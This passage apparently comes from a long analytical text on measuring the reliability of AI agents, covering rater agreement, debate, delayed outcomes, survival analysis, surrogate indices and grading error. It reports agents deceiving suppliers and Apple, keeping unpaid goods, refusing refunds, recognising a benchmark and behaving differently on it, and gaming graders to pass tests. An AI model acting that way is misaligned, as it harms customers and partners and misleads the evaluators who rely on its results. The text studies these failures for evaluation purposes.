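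Cooper gave most of the reference ratings, covering 946 of the 951 critiques, and five colleagues supplied the other 512 ratings. When two raters differed widely, they discussed the item, and either could add a revised rating while the original stayed on record. Cooper also rechecked the items on which the strongest model judges disagreed most with the reference. This must have caught some mistakes, but it covered only items where the models disagreed with the reference, so any error that Cooper shares with the models remains.

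A model's result is the distance between its ratings and the reference rater's. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* describes a version in which half of the penalty depends on the gap in overall quality scores, and the other half depends mostly on the other ratings. If the reference rater found a critique very unclear, only the overall quality and clarity ratings count, because the rater could not reliably judge the critique's other qualities.

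Cooper and colleagues also counted how often models put two critiques in the wrong order, and penalized worse mistakes more. GPT-5, the best of the 2025 models they tested, had an average penalty of 0.080, against 0.173 for random ratings. Letting models reason before they answered made little difference. The researchers suspect that developers train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over to rating critiques.

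No model can score higher than the reference, because the score measures agreement with it. A model that was a better philosopher than Cooper would lose points wherever it was right and Cooper was wrong. This hardly matters while models are fooled by the Aunt Dahlia argument, but as they improve, more of their remaining disagreement with the reference will come from the reference's own mistakes and preferences.

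### Debate and assisted judging

If no available judge knows enough, an evaluator can try to help one decide. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite verdicts and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. In the billing project, one debater argues that the company should accept the new code, and the other argues that the code charges customers twice when an annual subscription renews and cites the line responsible. The judge then has to check that line instead of the whole system.

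Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models argued over questions about a story that the judges had not read. Human judges who heard the debate answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor the debate. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. These gains are large, but the judges lacked only the text, which the debaters could quote. A judge of the billing system may have every file and still not understand how the files work together.

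A critic is a simpler kind of help. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code, and it caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review the same code. It also reported some problems that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. For a maintainer on day 20, a critic is probably more practical than a formal debate.

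Neither method solves the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a mistake, and an honest opponent may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to find the faulty step. The judge must then weigh a detailed case against a vague complaint. Cooper and colleagues think this problem is at least as serious in philosophy as elsewhere, and they included the clarity rating partly to penalise such arguments.

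The questions on which researchers can test debate also differ from those where people most need it. Khan and colleagues could count correct answers because their questions had an answer key. Questions about free will, or about whether one design is more maintainable than another, have no key, and Cooper and colleagues say it is less clear what the alternatives to debate would be for them. Good results on reading questions are some reason to trust debate on harder ones, but only if judges weigh arguments about design as well as they weigh quotations from a story.

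Debate makes more sense as evidence about what an informed judge would say, and it would be a mistake to define the true verdict as whatever the judge says after a debate. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' study got 12% of the questions wrong. Under that definition, they couldn't have got any wrong, and a company could improve its agent's reliability by hiring a more persuasive debater to defend the work.

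### When experts still disagree

The informed-judge account works best if well-informed judges would agree. Many evaluators assume they would, and treat disagreement between experts as noise around one right answer. Others think this assumption is false. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), an article about how people label data for machine learning, Aroyo and Welty called it a myth that every example has a single correct label.

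GDPval's 71% agreement is compatible with both views. Suppose each comparison has a right answer, and each expert independently finds it with probability *r*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so, leaving ties aside,

r² + (1 − r)² = 0.71,

which makes *r* about 0.82. A majority of three such experts would be right 92% of the time, and a larger panel would do better still. On this view, disagreement is a reason to hire more experts.

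Suppose instead that there is no right answer. On every comparison, 82% of experts prefer one piece of work and 18% prefer the other, all for considered reasons they wouldn't give up. Two experts picked at random again agree 71% of the time. A larger panel only measures the split more precisely. The 18% have made no mistake, and a customer who shares their taste will be unhappy with the majority's choice.

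The two views can give very different reliability scores. Suppose each change an agent writes would satisfy 60% of maintainers. If disagreement is noise and maintainers are right more often than not, a large enough panel would accept every change by majority vote, so the agent is 100% reliable. If disagreement reflects different standards, the agent is 60% reliable for a maintainer picked at random, and a score of 100% would badly mislead the other 40%.

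Repeated runs also differ, as they do when an instruction is ambiguous. If each review is an independent draw with a 60% chance of acceptance, a maintainer will accept eight of the agent's changes in a row less than 2% of the time. If instead 60% of maintainers like the agent's style and always accept its changes, while the rest never do, the chance that a randomly chosen maintainer accepts all eight is 60%.

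METR mostly follows the noise view in handling its 47 human-written changes. It divides by 68%, so an agent whose changes maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. This is reasonable if the maintainers rejected good changes by accident. If they have stricter standards than the people who first accepted those changes, 34% already correctly measures how often they would accept the agent's work. METR sees some subjectivity here, because the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to acceptable on average and disagreed mainly about the remaining 10%.

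Evaluators can find out which view fits a particular task by showing reviewers the same work again some months later, with its origin hidden. Reviewers who contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other are inconsistent, whereas reviewers who repeat their own verdicts but differ from one another have different standards. If a disagreement disappears in discussion once somebody points out an overlooked fact, it came from an error. Cooper and colleagues kept their raters' original scores, which makes this comparison possible, and they accept that some subjectivity remains.

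Some apparent disagreement between raters is only about how to use the rubric. Four raters scored a critique of approval voting, a system in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. Their ratings of the critique's strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but the rater who gave the highest strength also gave one of the lowest scores for centrality, and the four overall scores all lay between 0.27 and 0.35. A benchmark that required agreement on every line of the rubric would have wrongly counted this as a real disagreement.

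Neither view is likely to be right about a whole project. Whether the agent changed the discount rule is a question of fact, which maintainers can get wrong even if they all agree. Whether forty small files are more pleasant to work with than one enormous file may depend entirely on who will work with them. An evaluator could therefore ask reviewers to give a reason for each rejection, as METR did. Factual objections can go to whoever is best placed to check them, and the resulting verdict applies to everyone. For objections of taste, the evaluator should report what share of reviewers raised them and who those reviewers were, so that a company can see whether its own maintainers are likely to agree.

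## Outcomes that arrive long after the work

Reviewers can judge the billing system by day 20, but the company has to wait a year to learn whether maintenance became cheaper. This differs from a delay within the run. If the agent misreads a currency format on day 2 and the invoice totals stop matching on day 11, the day-14 verdict can still take the mistake into account, and the difficulty is mostly in tracing the cause. But if the altered discount rule charges customers twice in January, the failure happens after the run has ended, so anyone who wants a reliability figure on day 14 has to leave the case unresolved or make a prediction.

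### A simulated year in business

Business simulations test how agents cope with delays within a run. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. Over 3,000 to 6,000 messages, it finds suppliers online, orders by email and stocks the machine. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds, so a poor decision can take weeks to affect the accounts. The agent's score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

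Early agents could fail completely. In one run of the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't stock its machine, searched for a support team that didn't exist and declared the business closed. It then sent an angry email about the fees it was still paying. Current agents do far better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra ended the year with an average of $15,515 and GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. The averages for Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 were $11,182, $10,537 and $9,235, respectively.

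These are averages, so they don't directly measure reliability. An owner who needs at least $8,000 to stay in business would want to know how often an agent reaches that amount. A baseline also helps. In *AutoVend* (2026), agents managed a network of machines and paid for every restocking visit, and four of the five agents did worse than a simple rule-based program.

The final balance also leaves out harm that would cost money later. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that those were the real prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. A real business that behaved like this might lose its suppliers and customers in the second year, but the simulation ends after one year.

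An agent may also recognise the simulation. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 realised that it was taking Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and came twelfth. Its score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a real shop.

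Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* uses real businesses instead. As Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, three models each started five businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 per business. After 77 hours, all 15 had lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. But 77 hours is too short to judge a business, because new businesses usually spend money before they earn any. A ranking this early favours whichever agent spends least, and it doesn't show which of the 15 would have been profitable after a year.

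### Counting cases that are still open

Statisticians call a case censored if its final outcome hasn't occurred by the time of the analysis. Censoring corresponds to the "neither yet" verdict a monitor gives on a liveness property. For example, if a company follows ten agent-made changes for up to a year each and records when each first needs a repair, the changes that haven't needed one by the time of the analysis are censored.

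| Change | Months followed | Result so far | Changes still followed at that point | Estimated share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Repaired | 10 | 0.90 |
| B | 2 | No repair yet | 9 | 0.90 |
| C | 3 | Repaired | 8 | 0.79 |
| D | 4 | No repair yet | 7 | 0.79 |
| E | 5 | No repair yet | 6 | 0.79 |
| F | 6 | Repaired | 5 | 0.63 |
| G | 8 | No repair yet | 4 | 0.63 |
| H | 9 | Repaired | 3 | 0.42 |
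| I | 12 | Lasted the year | 2 | 0.42 |
| J | 12 | Lasted the year | 2 | 0.42 |

The last column is the Kaplan–Meier estimate,

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ),

where the product covers every time up to *t* at which a repair happened, nᵢ is the number of changes still under observation just before that time, and dᵢ is the number repaired. In month 3, for example, one of eight changes needed a repair, so the estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.90 × 7/8. An open case counts among the changes at risk for as long as the company has followed it, and then drops out.

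The estimate is that 42% of changes last a year. Counting the four open cases as successes would give 60%. Leaving them out would give two out of six, or 33%, which is too low because a change can fail in its first month but needs a full year to succeed. (With so few changes, even the 42% is very rough. Its standard error is about 21 percentage points.)

Counting open cases as successes is a worse mistake when agents are replaced often. If 5% of an agent's surviving changes fail each month, 95% are intact after one month but only 54% after twelve. A company that replaces its agent every few months would therefore tend to find that the newest agent has the best record, even if every agent is equally good.

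The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that the open cases face the same future risk as the cases followed for longer. This assumption fails if the recent changes came from a different model, or if the company started giving the agent harder work. The estimate also can't extend past the longest follow-up, so ten months of records can't show the risk of a fault appearing in month 11.

### How long agents' code lasts

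*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) applied this method to open-source code. It tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests (proposed changes) that 215 projects had accepted, following each line until someone modified it or 2025 ended. By the end of 2025, 28.0% of the lines written by agents had changed, compared with 34.5% of those written by humans.

Within the same project, an unmodified agent line was 17% less likely to change at any given time than an unmodified human line (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% interval 0.75 to 0.93). This analysis gave every pull request equal weight. When every line had equal weight instead, a few huge pull requests dominated the result and the difference was no longer clear. Agent and human lines changed at the same rate for the first two weeks, but after 90 days the hazard ratio was 0.65, so the difference would not have appeared in a two-week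 study.

Code can last without being good. As Rahman and colleagues point out, a line may stay unmodified because it works or because nobody has found the bug. They checked why people changed the code and found that bug fixes made up a similar share of the changes to agents' code (35.6%) and human code (32.5%). That is mildly reassuring, but people also leave code alone when they don't use it or are afraid to touch it. Conversely, a healthy billing system may change every time the company adds a price plan. The survival of lines is therefore only indirect evidence that code is cheaper to maintain.

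These figures also cover only changes that the projects accepted. If reviewers accept 60% of an agent's changes and 75% of those last a year, only 45% of its runs produce lasting work.

Other studies have reached different conclusions about whether agents' code lasts. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) describe two in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. One found that human lines outlast those of every agent it covered. The other found similar survival but a 49% higher rate of bug fixes and other corrections to agents' code. Because of this conflict, Rahman and colleagues repeated their own analysis in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to count lines or pull requests. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, changed sooner than human code in almost none of these analyses.

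For Devin, a more autonomous agent, the result depended on the statistical method. When the analysis treated every line as independent, Devin's code changed significantly sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. Only 3 remained significant once the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together, about as many as randomly shuffled labels produced. The safest conclusion is that the code accepted from mid-2025 agents was not obviously short-lived. All of it came from pull requests opened by August 2025, so it is weak evidence about the agents people use now.

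### Replaying a project's history

Researchers can avoid part of the wait by giving an agent a series of changes to the same software, so that its early decisions affect its later work. *SWE-CI* (2026) and *SWE-Milestone* (2026) do this. *SWE-Milestone* found that 12 frontier models scored over 80% on isolated tasks but at most 38% when they had to keep developing the same software.

 

Those two figures alone can't show how much of the drop comes from the agents' own earlier mistakes, since later work on a project may be harder anyway. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) separates these causes better by having an agent attempt each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from the code that its own earlier changes produced. The instructions, time limits and hidden tests are the same for both attempts.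 Both attempts at the first task start from identical code, so any difference there shows how much results vary by chance. Of the 200 later tasks, 145 build on earlier ones, so early mistakes have many chances to affect later work.

The billing company could do something similar by asking engineers to make some of last year's changes again on the new code. This would take weeks instead of a year, but it would test only the kinds of change the company has needed before.

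### Surrogates and what they assume

Instead of waiting a year, the company could rely on surrogates such as test results and review scores. Let W be 1 if an agent made a change and 0 if a person did, S the early measurements, X what the company knew beforehand, and Y the hours of repair over the next year. In 1989 Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write as

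W ⊥ Y | S, X.

Once the company knows the early measurements and the background facts, learning who made the change doesn't help it predict the repair hours. If an agent and a person make similar changes with the same test results and review scores, the agent's change should need no more repairs on average than the person's.

One measurement rarely meets this standard, so Athey and colleagues combine several into a surrogate index,

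μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

which is the average late outcome among past cases with the same early measurements and background. The company would first estimate the index from old changes whose repair hours it already knows. It would then calculate the index for each new change and compare the averages for agents and people. This gives the right answer on three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: after allowing for X, the choice of who makes each change is unrelated to how the change would turn out. Random assignment guarantees this.
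- Surrogacy: Prentice's criterion holds for the new changes.
- Comparability: the same early measurements and background imply the same distribution of late outcomes in the old changes as in the new ones.

The company can't test surrogacy or comparability from these data alone, because it doesn't yet know the repair hours for the new changes, and the old records don't show what agents would have done.

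The method has worked well in some settings. Athey and colleagues tested it on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results. An index based on the first six quarters came close to the programme's actual effect on long-run employment, with standard errors 35% smaller. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, an index matched estimates from 18 months of actual revenue. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (2023), Bernard, Lee and Wang got more mixed results from nine long trials in development economics. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, which they suggest accepting in exchange for greater precision.

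### When the surrogate improves and the outcome gets worse

A measure can predict a good outcome and still mislead about a treatment's effect. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. People with more irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart problems, so suppressing those heartbeats seemed sensible. A later trial assigned 755 heart-attack survivors to one of two such drugs and 743 to a placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* recounts that the researchers stopped the trial early because total mortality was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on the placebo.

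The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves a surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. It can happen with code too. Suppose human-written changes need 10 hours of repairs over the next year if they pass every test the first time, and 20 hours if they don't. An agent trained to pass tests gets more changes through the first time, but those changes need 18 hours of repairs because some satisfy the tests without solving the underlying problem.

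| Author | Pass first time | Predicted repairs per change | Actual repairs per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 15 hours | 15 hours |
| Agent | 80% | 12 hours | 18.4 hours |

Passing the first time is still a good sign for the agent's code, since 18 hours is less than 20. But the company would expect to save three hours per change and would instead lose more than three.

Random assignment would preserve unconfoundedness here. Surrogacy fails because, among changes that pass first time, the agent's need eight more hours of repairs than human changes do. Comparability also fails, because the company's estimate of 10 hours of repairs for changes that pass first time comes from human work and is wrong for a group that includes the agent's changes.

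Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three causes of the paradox, and each could apply to agents. The treatment may harm the outcome directly, as when an agent adds special cases just to pass a test. Something else may explain the link between surrogate and outcome. For example, careful people may both pass tests and write durable code, while an agent can learn to pass tests without that care. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate in some cases, while the surrogate matters in others. An agent might pass more tests on simple display code while most of the repair costs come from renewals.

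Athey and colleagues describe a similar problem in advertising. Clicks are a useful surrogate for sales if people who click on informative advertisements often buy the product, but clickbait can attract clicks without creating any interest in the product. They recommend adding measures, such as time spent on the website, to reduce the bias. This helps less if developers also train the agent on the added measures. A company should therefore keep some of its checks out of the agent's training and relearn the index from agents' finished work as soon as it has enough.

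### Delegated safety research

Research on AI alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend, is probably the hardest work of this kind to hand over to agents. Its late outcome is whether a future, more capable system turns out to be safe. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that some of this research is much easier to check than the rest. For example, people can test a method for detecting deception with experiments and check a proof with formal methods. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about delegating this easier-to-check work, and hopes that doing a great deal of it would help automate the rest.

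Carlsmith calls the remainder conceptual research, and defines it by how people can evaluate it, not by the thinking needed to produce it. An argument about how a much more capable system would behave in a situation nobody can safely create counts as conceptual research. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't, even though it was a huge conceptual advance, because people could test it with predictions and mathematics.

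Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without trying to deceive anyone, because human judgement has systematic flaws on tasks that lack clear criteria. Researchers can't safely test an advanced system by giving it the chance to cause serious harm, so they have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, and then judge how relevant the results are. That judgement also lacks clear criteria, so it is hard to check even when all the experiments are checkable.

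The evidence is also hard to combine. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a system safe. If their errors are independent, all five will be wrong about once in 100,000 cases. If they all rely on the same doubtful assumption, and are wrong only when it is false, all five will be wrong in 10% of cases. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be correlated because research outputs share assumptions.

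The methods for late outcomes don't help much here. A system that has never had a chance to cause serious harm is a censored case, and counting it as safe is the same mistake as counting open cases as successes. A surrogate index needs past cases with known outcomes, and none exist for systems more capable than today's. Carlsmith's plan still seems worth pursuing, since checkable results can expose bad methods early. But a high success rate on the checkable research would be weak evidence about the conceptual research, for the same reason that test results can mislead about maintenance.

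### What each response costs

Waiting a year is the most trustworthy way to judge the billing system, but the agent's mistakes may harm customers in the meantime. The company may also have replaced the agent by then, so the result would apply to a model it no longer uses. In alignment research, waiting could mean learning about mistakes through a disaster.

Prediction is fast, but it requires records of finished work similar to the new work. The simplest method is to treat the early effect as the late one, perhaps after multiplying it by a conversion factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on how companies judge long-run effects, calls this an "autosurrogate". Ranking businesses by their profit after 77 hours is nearly the same method. A proper surrogate index takes more data and care, and a company that uses one will discover any bias only when the real outcomes arrive.

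Scoring the process means judging how the agent worked, such as whether it tested the renewal rules or told suppliers the truth. This can catch misconduct that doesn't show in the final result, and it avoids marking the agent down for bad luck. But someone has to read thousands of messages, or trust a model to do so. Process scoring may also penalise an unusual method that works, and developers who train agents on these scores may get agents that only look careful.

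Splitting the work into parts lets the company check them early. On day 14, it could copy its database, move the clock forward to January and run the annual renewals, which would expose the double charges before any customer paid them. It could also have engineers make ten of last year's changes to the new code. If the new code is no worse than the old, this would take up to 300 hours, since changes to the old code averaged 30 hours each. The main risk is that these tests miss problems in how the parts work together or in something nobody thought to test.

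For the billing system, splitting is probably the best basis for the day 20 decision, because simulating January costs little compared with a double charge. Even after accepting the work, the company should record maintenance hours for the full year to find out whether its early checks predicted them. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogates that have matched long-run results in several studies. A library for agents would also have to record which model did the work and which measures its developers had trained it on, because a surrogate that worked for one agent may not work for another.

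## How much evidence a reliability figure needs

Whether a company waits a year for its verdicts or relies on early checks, some of those verdicts will be wrong. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the grader passes good work at rate *a* and bad work at rate *b*. The evaluator then observes a success rate of

ap + b(1 − p).

If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs (p = 0.9), and the grader passes 95% of successes (a = 0.95) and 20% of failures (b = 0.2), the observed success rate is 0.875, close to the true rate of 0.9. But if the runs and the grader's errors are independent, the observed rate implies a 0.34 chance of eight successes in a row (pass^8), while the true chance is 0.43.

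The same grader overstates the success rate of weak agents. An agent that never succeeds scores 20%, while one that never fails scores 95%, so the measured difference between any two agents is a quarter smaller than the true difference. At a true success rate of p = 0.8, wrongly passed and wrongly failed runs cancel out, so the average score is correct even though the grader misjudges 8% of the runs.

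An evaluator who knows *a* and *b* can recover the true rate as (observed rate − b)/(a − b). Estimating *a* and *b* requires a sample of more carefully judged runs, and good agents produce few bad runs from which to estimate *b*. Among 200 hand-checked runs of the agent above, only about 20 would be bad, so the estimate of *b* would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Wrong rejections also matter more as agents improve. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time, this grader rejects 5.75% of its runs, and 86% of those are good.

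### Broken tasks

These formulas treat grading errors as random, but many come from faults in particular tasks. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of a perfect agent's runs, pass^8 is 0.66 when the rejections are random but 0.95 when they all fall on the same 5% of tasks. More runs won't distinguish a broken task from one the agent can't do, because the agent fails both every time.

Such faults can be common, as they are in τ-bench's airline tasks. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked the answer keys for these tasks against the airline's written policy. In one task, the key required the agent to send a $150 certificate to a customer with a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer didn't want to do, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Another key accepted a booking with no checked bags but rejected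 an equally valid one with three. Some instructions told the agent to use "the credit card" when the customer had two on file.

Rabanser and colleagues count 24 faulty tasks among the 50 and use only the other 26 in their main results. The table averages the scores of the 13 agents on each of two Princeton University *Benchmark* pages, one for all 50 tasks and one for the clean ones.

| Measure | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
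|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44% | 62% |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Discrimination | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Safety | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Calibration improves because agents no longer lose points for being confident in correct work that the answer key marks wrong. Average outcome consistency doesn't change, which makes sense if agents failed many of the faulty tasks on every run. Consistency alone would have given an evaluator no reason to suspect that nearly half the tasks were faulty.

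Some agents must also have passed faulty tasks, because the most accurate agent scored 58.8% on the full set, and passing only the 26 clean tasks would give 52%. Where the key contradicts the policy, an agent can pass by breaking the rules.

Dropping faulty tasks leaves a smaller test, and the dropped tasks may have been harder even without their faults. Cuadron and colleagues repaired the tasks instead. The repairs raised GPT-5's score on the airline set from 45.3% to 78.9%, which moved it from last to first among the three models they tested. Some of that gain may come from clearer instructions making the tasks easier.

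One round of repairs may not be enough. *J-tau* had to fix another 6 of 50 airline tasks and 12 of 114 shop tasks in the release it translated. Checking tasks before publication works better. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a newer customer-service benchmark, reviewed all 580 of its tasks by hand and corrected 101 before including them. A person also attempted some of the tasks that every model had failed on every run. This is a good use of a reviewer's time, because if the person succeeds, the task is at least possible.

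### Agents that exploit the grader

The rate *b* at which a grader passes bad work also depends on the agent. Suppose two agents each do good work on 70% of runs, and the grader passes 95% of those good runs. One agent is honest, and the grader passes 20% of its bad runs, giving it a score of 72.5%. The other looks for loopholes and gets 90% of its bad runs through, giving it a score of 93.5%. An evaluator who measured *b* on the honest agent and used it to correct the other agent's score would badly overestimate that agent's reliability.

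METR therefore examines individual runs. It says language models and keyword searches flag possible cheating, and staff flag more by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which scores to change. These decisions take judgement and can greatly change the results, as GPT-5.6 Sol's two very different time horizons showed.

Evaluators who review only flagged runs don't know how many of the unflagged passes involved cheating. They can also read a random sample of unflagged passes, but if they find no cheating in 100 of them, the true rate among the rest could still be as high as 3%, which is too high to support a claim of 99% reliability.

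Fixing the tasks removes some loopholes for every agent. For the January 2026 version of its carefully built suite, METR removed 15 of the 170 original tasks and redefined another 40. These changes affected nearly a third of the original tasks within a year of the suite's first publication. Most of the affected tasks had confusing descriptions, were easy to exploit or had errors in their scoring programs.

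### How many successes are enough

Even with a perfect grader, a short record of success is weak evidence. An agent with reliability R has probability R^n of succeeding on all *n* independent runs. If this probability is below 5%, *n* successes in a row support the claim, with 95% confidence, that reliability is at least R.

| Runs, all successful | Reliability supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
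| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 26 | 89% |
| 31 | 91% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

A single failure raises the number of runs needed for 99% from 299 to 473.

METR's January 2026 suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. If an agent passed all 31, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its reliability on such tasks is at least about 91%. If we counted only the five tasks with measured human times, passing all of them would lower that bound to 55%.

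The ten companies that gave an agent their billing systems provide even less evidence. The agent's raw success rate was 90% by the tests, 70% by the maintainers' review and 60% by the year's costs. With 95% confidence, its success rate at such companies is at least 61%, 39% and 30%, respectively.

Broken tasks make high reliability figures even harder to support. Among 299 tasks, three broken ones would lower the reliability that a perfect agent could demonstrate from 99% to about 97.4%. Broken tasks are also much of the reason a 99% time horizon is hard to measure. If 2% of tasks at every length are broken, a perfect agent never scores above 98%, and its measured 99% horizon is zero. The share of wrong verdicts has to be far below 1% for a 99% horizon to be meaningful. METR gives sensitivity to broken tasks as one reason it doesn't report a 99% horizon.

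All these calculations assume that the tasks are a random sample of the work the claim covers, which is rarely true of benchmarks. METR, for example, acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing the tasks it added in January 2026. If 299 tasks were chosen for convenience, a perfect record on them supports a claim of 99% reliability only for similarly convenient tasks.

How much evidence a buyer needs also depends on whether a person reviews the agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate can be a useful assistant when someone checks its output, but unacceptable when it works unattended.

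### Why repeats add less than new tasks

METR runs each task six times, so its 31 long tasks give 186 runs. If those runs were independent, a perfect record would support 98.4% reliability. But they are not independent, because runs of the same task share its difficulty. If an agent always fails on one task in fifty, there is a 53% chance that a sample of 31 tasks includes none of the tasks it fails, and then repeating the sampled tasks cannot reveal the weakness.

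For estimating an average success rate, *k* runs of one task are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent runs, where ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between tasks. For GPT-5 on METR's tasks near its horizon, ρ is about 2/3 if it had an even chance on the third of them that gave mixed results. Six runs of a task are then worth about 1.4 independent runs, and even a thousand would be worth only 1.5.

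Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, which shows the same pattern across models. The task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding is only about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the runs were independent, it would be nearly eight times shorter, based on GPT-5's original slope.

Repeated runs of the same task show how erratic an agent is, and they are the right evidence for a job that someone will repeat exactly. A company that sends the same monthly report can test that report 299 times, as long as the conditions also stay the same. For an agent that will work on unfamiliar projects, a company should spend most of its testing budget on different projects.

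### Ultra-reliable software

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot show that software meets such a target. Showing it with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, the test would still take more than 300 years.

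Butler and Finelli also rejected the obvious alternative of having separate teams write several versions of the program, which then vote on the output. The calculated failure rate is tiny if the versions fail independently, but nobody can show that they do without a similarly impractical amount of testing. The same objection applies to having three agents check one another's work, particularly if all three use the same model.

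Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using Bayesian reasoning, which combines a prior belief with test results. If the prior belief is vague, a program that has run for *t* hours without failing has only about an even chance of running another *t* hours without failing. By the same reasoning, an agent that has completed 25 billing projects without a failure has about an even chance of completing the next 25 without one.

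Few people need a billing agent to be as reliable as an aircraft, but even 99% reliability is hard to demonstrate when projects are long. Running 299 two-week projects one after another would take more than eleven years. Running them in parallel would be faster, but someone would still have to find 299 billing systems and follow each for a year.

The main reply is that an assessor rarely starts from nothing. A simple design, a proof about part of the system or a long record with similar systems can justify some confidence before testing begins. Littlewood, Strigini and other researchers later developed conservative Bayesian inference to use such evidence without claiming too much for it. The assessor commits to only one statement, such as a probability θ that the system fails at most once in 1,000 runs. The method then assumes the least favourable prior that fits this statement. After *n*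 runs without a failure, the probability that the system fails on at most 1% of runs is at least

θ(0.999)^n / [θ(0.999)^n + (1 − θ)(0.99)^n].

If θ is 0.9, 83 successful runs bring this to 95%. If θ is 0.8, it takes 173. At θ = 0.5 it takes 326, which is more than the 299 in the earlier calculation, because the method assumes that a system outside the good half fails just over 1% of the time and is therefore hard to detect. (The two 95% figures also mean different things. Here it is the probability that the claim is true, while the earlier one limits how often an agent that misses the target would pass the test.)

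Prior evidence can cut the testing by more than two thirds, but only if it is already strong. For agents, the 90% is hard to justify. The record of last year's model is relevant if the new model fails in similar ways, but a company has little basis for assuming that when the developer has changed the training. Strict rules in the surrounding software are better evidence, though only about the failures they prevent.

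### A few runs, read closely

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving an agent one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting, and studying the logs in detail instead of trying for a large sample. It allows people to help with obstacles that are irrelevant to the ability being evaluated, such as a test that blocks automated users, as long as they record what they did.

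In the first evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times. Four of the interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash, and the fifth was the agent's fault because it couldn't find credentials it already had.

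A pass/fail grader would record only a success, but the logs show that the agent gave Apple an invented phone number instead of asking for a real one. Apple's reviewers approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing, so their approval is a poor measure of quality.

The logs also showed that only $25 of the total cost of about $1,000 went on making and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut its spending from $35 an hour to $3. Someone who saw only the total would have greatly overestimated the cost of submitting a second app.

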